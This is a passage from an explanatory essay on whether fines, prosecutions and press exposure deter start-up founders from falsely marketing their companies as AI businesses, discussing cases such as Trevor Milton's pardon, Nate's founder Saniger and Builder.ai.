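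A jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck company Nikola, of fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. In March 2025, while Milton was appealing, President Trump gave him a full and unconditional pardon.

### Whether the penalties deter anyone

These outcomes can't settle whether enforcement deters false claims, because nobody can count the founders who decided not to lie. If the label "AI start-up" attracts 15% to 50% more funding, as the investment firm MMC Ventures estimated in 2019, a company that would otherwise raise $10 million would raise roughly $1.5 million to $5 million more. A fine the size of Delphia's would take back only a small part of that.

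The chance of getting caught matters at least as much as the size of the fine. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of frauds at large listed companies come to light. Saniger allegedly sold $3 million of his own shares. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, a founder who cared only about money would be deterred from a $3 million fraud only if the total penalty, including repayment, exceeded $9 million. If start-ups get caught only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million.

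The risk of prison changes this calculation for most people, so the criminal cases deter more than the settlements do. Debevoise expect the Justice Department to keep scrutinising companies that present themselves as AI businesses, even when the alleged conduct is ordinary accounting fraud. Milton's pardon works against deterrence. It doesn't make another pardon likely, but a founder with powerful friends may now see a conviction as less final.

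Delay also weakens the threat of prosecution. Journalists questioned Nate's automation in June 2022, prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025, and the trial had not begun when the court set a conference for November 2026. Investors reacted much faster. The SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger failed to complete his next funding round after the 2022 article, and that investors lost substantially all of their money, tens of millions of dollars. A founder who needs to raise money every year or two may therefore have more to fear from a well-sourced article or a lender's audit than from a prosecutor. But an article is a threat only if investors read it and act on it, and Builder.ai's investors put in more than $400 million after the article about that company.
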